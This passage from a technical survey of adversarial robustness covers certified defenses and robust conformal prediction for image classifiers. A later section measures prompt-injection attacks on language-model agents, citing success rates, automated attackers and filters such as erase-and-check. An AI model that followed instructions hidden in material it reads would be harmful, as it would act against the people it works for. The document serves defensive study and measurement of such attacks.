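The two results for an unknown distribution assume that the attacker plans all the insertions in advance. Against an attacker who reacts to the learner, the known guarantees cover only certain families, such as linear classifiers. For those, the bound contains the fifth power of the number of inputs. For a CIFAR-10 picture, that power is about $3\times10^{17}$, far more rounds than any system will run.

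### Why these guarantees do not contradict Tramèr's theorem

Tramèr's theorem applies to a fixed detector, and its proof relies on the detector's outputs on inputs that the search tries but nobody has submitted. Rejectron's guarantee covers only the inputs in the test set. Rejectron may accept and misclassify an input close to one of them, so the search could return a wrong label. Adding that input to the test set could change what Rejectron rejects.

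The two theories also define an error differently. Suppose an attacker replaces a picture of a cat with an ordinary picture of a dog. In Tramèr's setting, the detector must answer "cat" or reject the input, which is reasonable only because the perturbation limit rules out such large changes. Without that limit, no fixed detector could meet Tramèr's definition. Goldwasser and colleagues count "dog" as correct, which is why they can allow arbitrary inputs.

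In the sequential setting, the learner updates after receiving each correct label, and the guarantee limits only the total number of errors. An attacker can still choose where those errors occur. A filter that rechecks each day's uploads at night could use the guarantee for whole test sets, but a car has to act on each frame immediately and rarely receives the correct label afterwards.

Tramèr's theorem ignores computing power, but some recent work limits it for both attacker and defender. In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) found that detecting attacked inputs and answering them correctly are again equivalent for classification, but not for tasks with many acceptable answers, such as generating text. Under cryptographic assumptions, they construct a task in which a defender can answer attacked inputs correctly but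 cannot detect them, the opposite of what detector research usually assumes.

An expanded version, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025), explains why proofs for classification do not extend to tasks where a model generates answers. If two classifiers disagree about an input, at least one is wrong, so a defender can treat disagreement as a warning. The same reasoning does not apply to generated answers, because two different answers may both be right.

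## Uncertainty estimates with worst-case guarantees

An attacked picture is no longer exchangeable with the calibration pictures, but the original still is. Certification methods can prove how far an allowed change to the picture can move the score that decides which labels enter the prediction set. One can then enlarge the set enough in advance to allow for that change in score.

### Raising the threshold

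Asaf Gendler and colleagues introduced *robust conformal prediction* in 2022. Suppose ordinary calibration gives a threshold of 0.80 for 90% coverage, and no allowed change to the picture can move any label's score by more than 0.05. A true label that scored at most 0.80 on the original picture then scores at most 0.85 on the attacked one. The method raises the threshold to 0.85, so every prediction set that would have contained the true label still does, and coverage stays at 90% or above.

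The drawback of a higher threshold is larger prediction sets. If the score is one minus the confidence, a threshold of 0.80 admits every label with at least 20% confidence, and 0.85 admits every label with at least 15%. A picture with confidences of 70% for "cat", 17% for "dog" and 13% for "fox" gets the set {cat} at 0.80 and {cat, dog} at 0.85, even if nobody has attacked it.

In general, let $s(x,y)$ be the score of label $y$, $\hat q$ the ordinary threshold and $m$ a proven limit on how far the score can move within distance $\varepsilon$. The robust set for a received picture $\tilde x$ is

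$$C_\varepsilon(\tilde x) = \{\,y : s(\tilde x, y) \le \hat q + m\,\}.$$

Like robust risk, this guarantee is an average over worst cases. It allows for the most harmful change to each picture, but the 90% is an average over pictures and calibration sets.

### How far a score can move

Gendler and colleagues obtain $m$ from smoothing. They average the score over noisy copies of the picture and apply $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse normal distribution function. An attack of L2 size $\varepsilon$ can move the result by at most $\varepsilon/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. For example, with $\sigma = 0.25$ and $\varepsilon = 0.125$, an average score of 0.80 becomes 0.84 on the new scale. The attack can raise this to at most 1.34, which corresponds to an average score of 0.91.

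The average has to be estimated by sampling, and the original method did not correct for sampling error, so its guarantee holds only in the limit of infinitely many noisy copies. Later versions added the correction but needed around 10,000 copies per picture to produce reasonably small sets. BinCP, a 2025 method that uses a quantile of the noisy scores instead of their average, needs about 200.

VRCP, from 2024, replaces the sampling with a neural network verifier. The operator can use the verifier to compute the highest score that each calibration picture's true label could reach under attack, and calibrate on those scores. New pictures then need no extra work. Alternatively, the operator can calibrate as usual and run the verifier on each new picture. Both options are hard to apply to large networks because verifiers have difficulty with them.

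Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, use networks whose scores cannot change faster than a built-in limit $L$. Their method, lip-rcp, turns the class score $f_y$ into a conformal score with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1:

$$s(x,y) = 1 - \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{f_y(x)-b}{T}\right)$$

The constants $b$ and $T$ set the position and width of the S-shaped curve. The sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, so the score can move by at most $m = L\varepsilon/(4T)$. With $L = 1$, $T = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, this gives $m = 0.05$, as in the opening example. Computing $m$ takes no extra runs of the network.

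### One noisy copy per picture

RCP1, the method of Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, does not bound the score at all:

1. Add Gaussian noise once to each calibration picture and compute the score of its true label.
2. Set the threshold for a stricter coverage target than the one required.
3. Add noise once to each new picture and form its prediction set as usual.

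For a required coverage of $1-\beta$ under attacks of L2 size $r$, the stricter target is

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-\beta) + \frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

To guarantee 90% at $r = 0.25$ with $\sigma = 0.5$, the operator calibrates for 96.3%.

Because of the noise, coverage is random even for a single picture. If the set contains the true label with probability $p$ over the noise, the smoothing theorem implies that an attack cannot lower this probability below $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma)$. This bound is convex in $p$, so when pictures differ in $p$, the average of their bounds is at least the bound at their average $p$. For example, suppose half the pictures have $p = 100\%$ and the other half 80%. With $r/\sigma = 0.5$, average coverage under attack is at least 81.7%, compared with 78.3% if every picture had $p = 90\%$.

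This guarantee averages over the random noise as well as over pictures and calibration sets. The earlier methods ensure that each covered picture stays covered under attack, while RCP1 ensures only that attacked pictures are covered often enough overall. An operator who reused the same noise would lose the guarantee, because an attacker could tailor the attack to that noise.

The same idea works for outputs other than labels. Zargarbashi and colleagues applied it to a network that marks cars in street scenes, requiring it to miss at most 15% of the car pixels on average. Cars fill 5.4% of the pixels, and the ordinary method marked 8.3% as car. Protection against L2 changes of up to 0.06 raised this to 11.0%.

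### Coverage, set size and cost

The table gives results for a 90% coverage target. The measured coverage is for unaltered pictures, and it exceeds 90% because the methods include a margin for possible attacks. CAS is a smoothing method from 2024.

| Data | Method | L2 radius | Average set size | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | RCP1 | 0.06 | 2.7 labels | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | RCP1 | 0.25 | 3.7 | 96.6% |
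| CIFAR-10 | RCP1 | 0.50 | 5.3 | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | RCP1 | 0.75 | 10 | 100% |
| ImageNet | CAS | 0.02 | 1,000 | 100% |
| ImageNet | lip-rcp | 0.02 | 111 | 97.4% |
| ImageNet | RCP1 | 0.06 | 14 | 92.1% |
| ImageNet | RCP1 | 0.25 | 34 | 96.4% |
| ImageNet | RCP1 | 0.50 | 98 | 98.9% |

A prediction set with all 1,000 ImageNet labels does nothing to narrow down the answer. Massena and colleagues gave CAS 1,024 noisy copies of each picture, about a tenth of what such methods need, so its result is at least partly due to limited computation. Even with so few copies, CAS took 7.9 seconds per picture, compared with 0.012 seconds for lip-rcp. They could not run VRCP on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, they report that lip-rcp produced smaller sets than the verification and smoothing methods they tested.

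The radius of 0.02 is very small. If pixel values range from 0 to 1 and the attacker must save the image in whole brightness levels, the attacker could change only 26 of its 150,528 values by one level each. RCP1's prediction sets on ImageNet are smaller at 25 times this radius than lip-rcp's are at 0.02. The two methods use different networks, so this is not a clean comparison of their bounds, but RCP1 has the advantage of working with any network.

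At a radius of 0.25 on CIFAR-10, RCP1 uses one noisy copy of each picture and produces sets about as large as those of BinCP with 150 copies. With 200 copies, BinCP's sets are smaller by a quarter of a label. Cleaning a thousand ImageNet pictures with a diffusion model and classifying them with a vision transformer takes 33 seconds with one noisy copy of each picture and 71 minutes with 128. With a single copy, however, the same picture can get a small set on one draw of the noise and a large one on the next.

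RCP1 probably fails at radius 0.75 on CIFAR-10 because it had too little calibration data. The stricter target at that radius is 99.7%, which needs about 370 calibration images, and the experiment used about 205. With too few images, the threshold has to be infinite, as in ordinary conformal prediction.

Average size can also be misleading. At radius 0.25 on ImageNet, RCP1's sets average 34 labels. Some are too long to act on, but 29% have five or fewer labels, which is few enough to be useful.

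### Auditing ordinary prediction sets

Someone who wants small prediction sets can keep the ordinary threshold and calculate how far an attack could reduce coverage. Massena and colleagues do this with separate labeled pictures. If the threshold is 0.80 and an attack can move scores by at most 0.05, every picture whose true label scores 0.75 or less stays covered. If 4,200 of 5,000 pictures (84%) meet this condition, coverage under attack is at least about 81% after a correction for sampling error.

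The auditor chooses this bound's failure probability (one in 10,000 in the experiments), and the bound holds for all attack sizes at once. It also applies to the particular calibration set in use, whereas the usual guarantee averages over calibration sets. Gendler and colleagues had offered a similar bound, but Massena and colleagues found that it wrongly ignored the fact that the threshold had been fitted to the same pictures used to measure coverage.

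### Calibrating on attacked pictures

A less demanding approach is to attack the calibration pictures and use their scores to set the threshold. If the attacker then uses the same method at the same strength, the calibration and test pictures are exchangeable again and the ordinary proof applies. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) examines the case where the strengths differ. It shows that, for small attacks, a stronger calibration attack gives higher coverage, and that coverage stays within a chosen band over a range of test attacks.

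The tests used the one-step attack on four image collections, with calibration at L-infinity limits of 8/255 and 16/255. With a 90% target, coverage stayed between 88% and 92% over a range of attack strengths around the calibration value. Adversarial training made the sets considerably smaller.

This guarantee is much weaker than that of robust conformal prediction because it depends on the attack method. The theory does not bound coverage if the attacker uses a stronger search, such as projected gradient descent, within the same limit. But calibration on attacked data works at L-infinity limits far beyond what the L2 guarantees cover.

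### Attacks on the size of the set

An attacker may leave the true label in the prediction set and add so many wrong labels that the set becomes useless. If the system abstains whenever a set has more than one label, this is an underconfidence attack. A coverage guarantee does not prevent it, because the set still contains the true label.

Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, built such an attack, called OPSA. With $f_y$ as the score of the true class, it looks for the change $\delta$ that maximises

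$$\sum_k \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{f_k(x+\delta) - f_y(x+\delta)}{T}\right).$$

For a small $T$, this is roughly the number of classes that score higher than the true one. Any set that contains the true label must also contain those classes, so the attacker does not need to know the threshold. Bao and colleagues also trained a network against the attack. The table gives average set sizes on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity limit of 8/255.

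| Training | Unaltered | Projected gradient, 40 steps | OPSA, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step adversarial training | 2.00 | 7.07 | 7.29 |
| Projected-gradient training | 4.15 | 4.47 | 4.50 |
| TRADES | 1.51 | 3.97 | 4.02 |
| Training against OPSA | 1.24 | 3.24 | 3.11 |

Coverage stayed between 88% and 91% in every cell because the calibration images had undergone the same attack, so the damage appears only in the size of the prediction sets. OPSA is hardly stronger than projected gradient descent, and it is slightly weaker against the network trained to resist OPSA. The gains from training against OPSA are also uneven. On CIFAR-100, the network trained this way had sets of 33.7 labels under the 40-step attack, compared with 32.0 for TRADES.

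A proven limit on the score also restricts this kind of attack. In the opening example, a label enters the robust set if its score on the attacked picture is at most 0.85, so its score on the original was at most 0.90, no matter how the attacker changed the picture. If $m$ is small, the robust set may contain only a few more labels than the ordinary set.

### Answering only with a certificate

A certificate can also serve as the acceptance rule. If a system answers only when the received picture has a certified radius of at least $\varepsilon$, it never gives an answer that an attack of that size has changed. This guarantee holds for every picture, not just on average.

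GloRo networks, which Klas Leino, Zifan Wang and Matt Fredrikson introduced in 2021, build the rule into a Lipschitz-bounded network as an extra "abstain" class. If $F_B$ is the score of the runner-up, the score of the extra class is in essence

$$F_B(x) + \sqrt{2}\,L\,\varepsilon.$$

The network predicts the extra class when the leading score is ahead by less than $\sqrt{2}L\varepsilon$, a margin too small for a certificate. The ordinary training loss includes the extra class alongside the real ones, so the network learns to keep its margins large.

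The rule makes a network abstain on some pictures it would label correctly, even when there is no attack. At an L2 radius of 36/255, the largest LipNeXt network for CIFAR-10 would abstain on 11% of all pictures despite having the right label for them, which is the gap between its standard and certified accuracy.

An attacker can also force an abstention by moving a picture close to a boundary. Preventing this takes twice the certified radius, because a picture certified at $2\varepsilon$ still has a certified radius of at least $\varepsilon$ after a change of size $\varepsilon$. LipNeXt's certified accuracy at 72/255 is 68.6%, so the system would still answer correctly on at least that share of pictures under any attack of size 36/255.

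### Proxy certificates

Randomized smoothing can certify larger networks, but it needs thousands of runs per picture. In November 2026, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, proposed replacing most of those runs with a *proxy certificate*, ProxC, that may be wrong on a small, controlled share of inputs:

1. Collect a few hundred unlabeled pictures and run the full smoothing certificate on each.
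2. Add noise once to each picture and record the network's confidence in the predicted label.
3. Choose the lowest confidence threshold that few enough uncertified pictures exceed.
4. For a new picture, find the label by a vote over 50 noisy copies. Then run one more noisy copy and accept the label if its confidence exceeds the threshold.

A *false approval* occurs when the proxy accepts a picture whose label the attack has changed. This can happen only if the original picture had no certificate, so limiting how often the proxy accepts uncertified pictures also limits false approvals. An attack can make acceptance more likely, but smoothing limits the increase. For a false-approval limit of 5%, a radius of 0.14 and $\sigma = 0.5$, the proxy may accept at most 2.7% of uncertified pictures when there is no attack. With 500 calibration pictures, it may accept no more than 12.

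These results are for ImageNet at a radius of 0.14. The fallback version runs the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an image.

| Method | Accepted | Accepted and correct | Runs to certify | Runs in total | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | 70.06% | 56.08% | 1,950 | 2,000 | For every picture |
| Lipschitz-bounded network (2023) | – | 35.0% | 1 | 1 | For every picture |
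| Proxy alone | 56.11% | 48.53% | 1 | 51 | On average |
| Proxy with fallback | 72.35% | – | 779 | 829 | On average |

The measured false-approval rate was 2.29%. The fallback version's acceptance rate is 2.29 percentage points higher than smoothing's, and the extra pictures are those that only the proxy accepts. The false-approval rate is cautious because it counts every accepted picture without a smoothing certificate, even if no attack could change its label. The 35.0% figure is from an older network, and LipNeXt now reaches 41.2% at this radius with a guarantee for every picture.

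The proxy alone uses about a fortieth of the runs and keeps most of smoothing's correct answers, so it seems well suited to bulk work such as auditing a large data set. The tradeoff gets worse as the radius grows: at 0.5, the proxy accepts 29.0% of ImageNet pictures, while smoothing accepts 54.7%. The fallback version also lets an attacker waste computation, because each picture that the proxy rejects triggers another 1,950 runs.

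Some groups of pictures differ widely from the average. The 2.29% of all inputs is about 4% of the accepted pictures. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.12, 6% of the accepted pictures had no smoothing certificate, but the share was about 12% for cats and deer. It was 10% to 11% for pictures with confidence just above the threshold and 0.1% for the most confident tenth. An attacker who can choose the starting picture would therefore choose one from a class with a high share, such as cats, with confidence just above the threshold.

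Zargarbashi and colleagues also attacked CIFAR-10 images with a version of projected gradient descent designed for smoothed classifiers. At a radius of 0.25, the proxy accepted 28% of the attacked images, with a false-approval rate of 0.26%. At radii of 0.75 and above, calibration failed and the proxy rejected everything. This test supports the guarantee, although the attack started from ordinary test images rather than the weakest ones.

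### Certified low confidence on unfamiliar inputs

Certificates can also limit confidence on inputs for which no label is right. Feng and colleagues altered images of house numbers so that networks trained on CIFAR-10 gave them low uncertainty. A proven upper limit on confidence would rule this out within the perturbation set. In 2020, Julian Bitterwolf, Alexander Meinke and Matthias Hein proposed training networks to have such a limit. Their method gives the network unfamiliar pictures during training, uses interval bounds to calculate an upper limit on its confidence anywhere near each one, and trains the network to lower that limit.

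For example, suppose a network has ten classes and the bounds prove that no class score can exceed another by more than 0.5 near some unfamiliar picture. The confidence there can be at most

$$\frac{e^{0.5}}{e^{0.5}+9} \approx 15.5\%.$$

Interval bounds restrict the size and accuracy of the classifier, so the same researchers later moved them to a second, smaller network. It estimates the probability $p$ that the input is of a familiar kind, and the system's confidence in class $k$ becomes

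$$p\cdot c_k + \frac{1-p}{K},$$

where $c_k$ is the ordinary classifier's confidence and $K$ is the number of classes. If the bounds prove that $p$ stays below 10% near an unfamiliar picture, the confidence with ten classes is at most 19%, even if the classifier is completely certain. The classifier itself needs no certificate and can be as large as the designer likes.

This protection covers only unfamiliar inputs. A picture of a cat altered so that the network classifies it as a dog is still a familiar kind of picture, so the limit on $p$ does not lower the confidence in "dog".

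### Error bounds that grow with distance

For networks that predict a number, such as a distance or a steering angle, a worst-case bound on the error itself is possible. Let $f$ be the true function and $\hat f$ the network. Suppose neither can change faster than $L_f$ and $L_{\hat f}$ respectively, the nearest training input lies at distance $d$, and the network's error there is $e$. On the way to the new input, the two functions can drift apart by at most $(L_f + L_{\hat f})\,d$, so

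$$|\hat f(x) - f(x)| \;\le\; e + (L_f + L_{\hat f})\,d.$$

With an error of 0.1 and both constants equal to 2, the bound is 0.3 at a distance of 0.05 and 2.1 at a distance of 0.5. By construction, the uncertainty therefore grows with distance from the data, which ordinary ReLU networks do not ensure.

In *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025) develop a more refined version for networks that end in splines, smooth curves pieced together from polynomials. The splines are anchored at training points, and the error bound depends on the distance to the nearest anchor. The method is about four times faster than an ensemble of comparable networks. In a simulated control task with several moving agents, it reduced the average collision rate from 1.8% to 1.1%. Some collisions remained, so bounding the prediction error was not enough to make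 the controller safe.

The bound holds only if $L_f$ is known. Training data can show that the true function changes at least at some rate, but not that it never changes faster. Engineers may know the limit for a physical system, but image classification usually has no such limit, because the correct label jumps from one class to another.

A small attack also barely changes the distance to the training data, so the bound would not reveal it. The bound limits the error at the altered input. To cover the difference between the prediction there and the true value at the original input, the operator has to add $L_f\,\varepsilon$ to the bound for an attack of size $\varepsilon$.

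### Attacks outside the perturbation set

All the guarantees against attack depend on the perturbation set, and some fade gradually when an attacker goes beyond it. The smoothing formula shows how this works for RCP1. Suppose the operator has calibrated for 90% coverage at an L2 radius of 0.25, with $\sigma = 0.5$:

| Actual L2 size of the attack | Guaranteed coverage |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 90% |
| 0.50 | 78% |
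| 1.00 | 41% |
| 1.74 | 4.5% |

The last row is the L2 size of an attack that changes every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255. These are lower bounds, so real coverage may be higher, but little coverage is guaranteed at this limit, which most research on adversarial training uses. In preliminary trials on CIFAR-100, Qian and Xing found that Gendler and colleagues' method failed to keep its target coverage under an L-infinity attack of 8/255. This does not contradict the theorem, which covers only L2 changes up to the chosen radius.

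A larger radius helps only up to a point, because the prediction sets grow with it. On ImageNet, RCP1's average set grows from 98 labels at radius 0.5 to 275 at 0.75, and at 1.0 it contains all 1,000. Stickers and rotations can easily produce L2 changes larger than 1.0.

If an attack is larger than the guarantee covers, failure is harder to notice with a certify-or-abstain rule than with prediction sets, because a certified wrong label looks like any other answer. A prediction set may still contain the true label, and a large set at least shows the user that the prediction is uncertain.

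The attacker can also choose the original picture without changing the perturbation set. Every coverage guarantee here, and the proxy's false-approval limit, assumes that the original pictures come from the same source as the calibration pictures. A certificate for an individual picture does not need that assumption, but it does not help if the network already misclassifies the original.

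## Worst-case failures and uncertainty in language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The system picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. Many such systems are now *agents*, which also read web pages, edit files and send emails.

Measuring robust accuracy requires a perturbation set and a correct label, and text provides neither. Adding "not" can reverse an instruction, while a complete rewrite may preserve its meaning, so the number of changed words is a poor measure of whether two texts mean the same thing. A request such as "summarise my inbox" also has many acceptable answers, so no single one can serve as the correct label.

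Evaluators usually define a bad behaviour and check each output for it. The judge can be a program that looks for a forbidden action, such as a payment, or it can be another model. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, suggest defining "writes buggy code" as the event that GPT-4 finds a bug when asked to look for one. The measured failure rate then depends on the judge as well as the model being tested.

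### Repeated attempts

If each attempt causes a failure with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If a language model fails on each attack attempt independently with probability $p = 0.1\%$, the probability of at least one failure is 9.5% after 100 attempts, 63% after 1,000 and 95% after 3,000. Keeping that probability below 1% over 1,000 attempts requires a failure rate of about one in 100,000 per attempt.

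Real attack attempts are not independent, partly because some systems are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks succeed half the time on one system in ten and never on the rest. The average success rate is 5%, so assuming independence gives a 99.4% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts on a randomly chosen system. The true chance is about 10%. An attacker who learns from failed attempts can do better than the independence assumption predicts, and a defender who blocks suspicious accounts can make later attempts impossible.

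### Success rates for prompt injection

In a *prompt injection* attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads while working for somebody else. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so the participants had not run out of working attacks.

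Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound for attacks limited to one turn, because participants saw the agent's conversation and knew which action they had to make it take. This bound can hold only if attackers are no more skilled than the participants. On a benchmark of very strong attacks, a single attempt against the same Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

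The table compares the measured success rate after several attempts with the rate predicted by the formula for independent attempts. The figures for Fable 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 come from Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026). VentureBeat reports those for Opus 4.6, which was operating a computer through its graphical interface.

| Model | Success at one attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | If independent |
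|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Nearly 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 15 | 6.5% | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 15 | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 15 | 1.0% | 1.5% |

The formula's predictions are roughly right for a few attempts but far too high for many attempts, as expected if some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. The last three rows come from a benchmark of 1,804 attacks that the security firm Gray Swan selected because they worked on many models. On that benchmark, the best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%.

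A fixed list of attacks can make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic also gives results for Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan then built a stronger version by training it longer on more varied attacks. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios with at least one success. All the models reasoned at length before answering.

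| Model | First attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% (31) | 86.87% (40) | 34.09% (39) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% (7) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |

If every attempt on Fable 5.1 had the same 9.26% chance of success, a scenario would have about a four in a billion chance of surviving 200 attempts. Yet nine of the 40 scenarios survived. The stronger attacker broke most of those nine too, so their survival was poor evidence of safety. Against Opus 5, the stronger attacker raised the success rate from under 3% to over 90% with no change to the model or the scenarios, and Opus 5 went from looking safer than Fable 5.1 to looking less safe.

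The safeguard checks incoming material for injected instructions before the model acts on it. It cut the share of attacks on Fable 5.1 that succeeded by more than three quarters, but the number of vulnerable scenarios fell only from 38 to 36. The safeguard therefore helps a lot against an attacker with one or two tries, but hardly at all against one with 200.

These figures partly measure the older Opus 4.8, because a separate classifier passed it 95% of Fable 5.1's requests in the first test. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, but the classifier selected those requests, so they are not a random sample. Comparisons between developers need even more caution. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers another developer's model, notes that Shade trained against Claude models, so its success against other models may not be comparable.

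Anthropic considers the Shade tests much more permissive than real conditions, because a real attacker rarely knows the exact setting or gets 200 unnoticed tries. But one successful email sent to a thousand inboxes could compromise every agent that summarises it. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, similarly warns that 6,000 failed attempts in one case do not guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail. If the attempts were independent draws from one source, they would show with 95% confidence that attacks from that source succeed less than 0.05% of the time, but this bound would not apply to a more sophisticated attacker outside that source.

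### Forecasting failures from a smaller sample

A developer may test a model on a thousand queries and then release it to users who send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the failures that such a test is too small to show. Because the model picks tokens at random, the same query can produce a harmless answer one time and a harmful one the next. Its *elicitation probability* is the chance that one answer shows the bad behaviour. If query $i$ has elicitation probability $p_i$, the chance of at least one failure is

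$$1-\prod_i (1-p_i).$$

With 100,000 queries at one in 100,000 each, this is again 63%, though no single query looks dangerous.

Usually a few queries carry most of the risk, so the forecast concentrates on the highest probabilities. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that only one query in $n$ reaches. Jones and colleagues assume that for large $n$

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-c}$$

and fit the constants $C$ and $c$ to the ten highest probabilities in the test set. For example, suppose one query in 100 reaches $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 reaches $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds, and the formula applies the same factor at each further tenfold step. One query in 10,000 should then reach $10^{-2.67}$, or 0.2%, and one in 100,000 should reach 1.7%.

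They tested this on requests for information about dangerous substances, using Claude 3 and 3.5 models. From test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fitted a log-normal distribution to all the queries, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It also made the more dangerous mistake, underestimating the risk, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method.

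The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, which is much smaller than the increase from a thousand queries to billions. The method also assumes the later queries come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the model, so their forecasts cover repeated use of known kinds of query and not the discovery of new kinds.

### Estimating very rare outputs directly

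Wu and Hilton tried to estimate failure probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion without extrapolating from more common failures. They used transformers with one, two or four layers and asked how often a random input would make a chosen token the model's top prediction. They ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs to closely approximate the true probabilities for comparison. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs, too few for plain random sampling to find most of the events.

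*Importance sampling* draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the event more common, then corrects for the change by giving each occurrence less weight. If the event happens on one input in a million, and the new distribution makes those inputs 10,000 times as likely, the event happens in 1% of draws and each occurrence counts as 1/10,000 of one. Wu and Hilton used gradients to find tokens that raise the target's score, much as an attacker would.

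Their alternative, *activation extrapolation*, can work without finding a single failure. One version records the model's internal values just before the output on 65,536 inputs and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part to make 4.3 billion artificial records, and counts how many would produce the target token. The method is accurate only if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

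Importance sampling gave the better estimates, and both approaches beat plain sampling. But importance sampling can fail when inputs that cause failures are hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces a given 256-bit code is infeasible, but the probability that a random input produces it is easy to estimate as about $2^{-256}$.

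Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reran the methods Wu and Hilton had tested on the same small models and found that importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known probabilities, which removed the zeros. This adjustment is impossible in practice because those probabilities are what the methods are supposed to estimate. Activation extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events.

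Parulekar and Liu also adapted multi-level splitting, which Webb and colleagues had used for image classifiers, to a language model's internal values. Its estimates had less bias but varied more from token to token. Multi-level splitting did better when over- and underestimates were penalized about equally, while activation extrapolation did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. A safety auditor might reasonably prefer overestimates.

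All these experiments concern one token from a tiny model. Wu and Hilton also drew each input token independently, which produces text that hardly anyone would write, and they point out that a developer could filter out a single dangerous token. Parulekar and Liu describe a 2026 method by Angell and colleagues for whole answers. The method alters a model's internal values to make harmful answers to a fixed query more common, then corrects for the change as importance sampling does. It covers only that query and does not search for the worst one.

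### Certificates for edited text

A certificate for text can measure changes by the number of tokens inserted, deleted or replaced. Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that insertion and deletion are opposites. A defender who expects inserted tokens therefore has to check what happens when tokens are deleted.

Erase-and-check, which Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023, defends against adversarial prompts with a filter for harmful requests. Suppose an attacker may add up to 20 tokens to the end of a request. The defender runs the filter on the received text and on the 20 versions made by removing the last token, the last two, and so on up to the last 20, and rejects the text if the filter flags any of them. One of these 21 texts is the original request, so the attacker cannot hide a request that the filter would have caught. If the attacker may insert tokens anywhere, the number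 of versions grows quickly. A 100-token message with up to three insertions has 166,751. Checking more versions also makes the defender more likely to reject a harmless request.

Randomized smoothing can use deletion as its noise. Suppose the system deletes each token with 90% probability and takes a vote over many such copies. If the attacker has inserted three tokens, all three vanish from 73% of the copies, and those copies are indistinguishable from noisy copies of the original. A label with 64% of the votes on the received text would therefore have had a majority on the original too. However, the classifier receives only about a tenth of the text in each copy. Zargarbashi and colleagues propose their proxy certificates partly to make smoothing computationally feasible for language models.

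Neither method suits prompt injection, where the attacker often controls a whole document. The *Beam Model Technical Report* deliberately tested injections in places that could hold text of any length. With 500 inserted tokens, the chance that random deletion removes them all is about $10^{-23}$.

Lipschitz bounds face a different problem, because a transformer's *attention* layers can be arbitrarily sensitive. Attention replaces each token's vector with a weighted average over the sequence, and the weights depend on products of the vectors. Take three tokens with the one-number vectors $u$, $s$ and $-s$, and use the plain products as scores. The output for the first token is

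$$\frac{u\,e^{u^2} + s\,e^{us} - s\,e^{-us}}{e^{u^2}+e^{us}+e^{-us}}.$$

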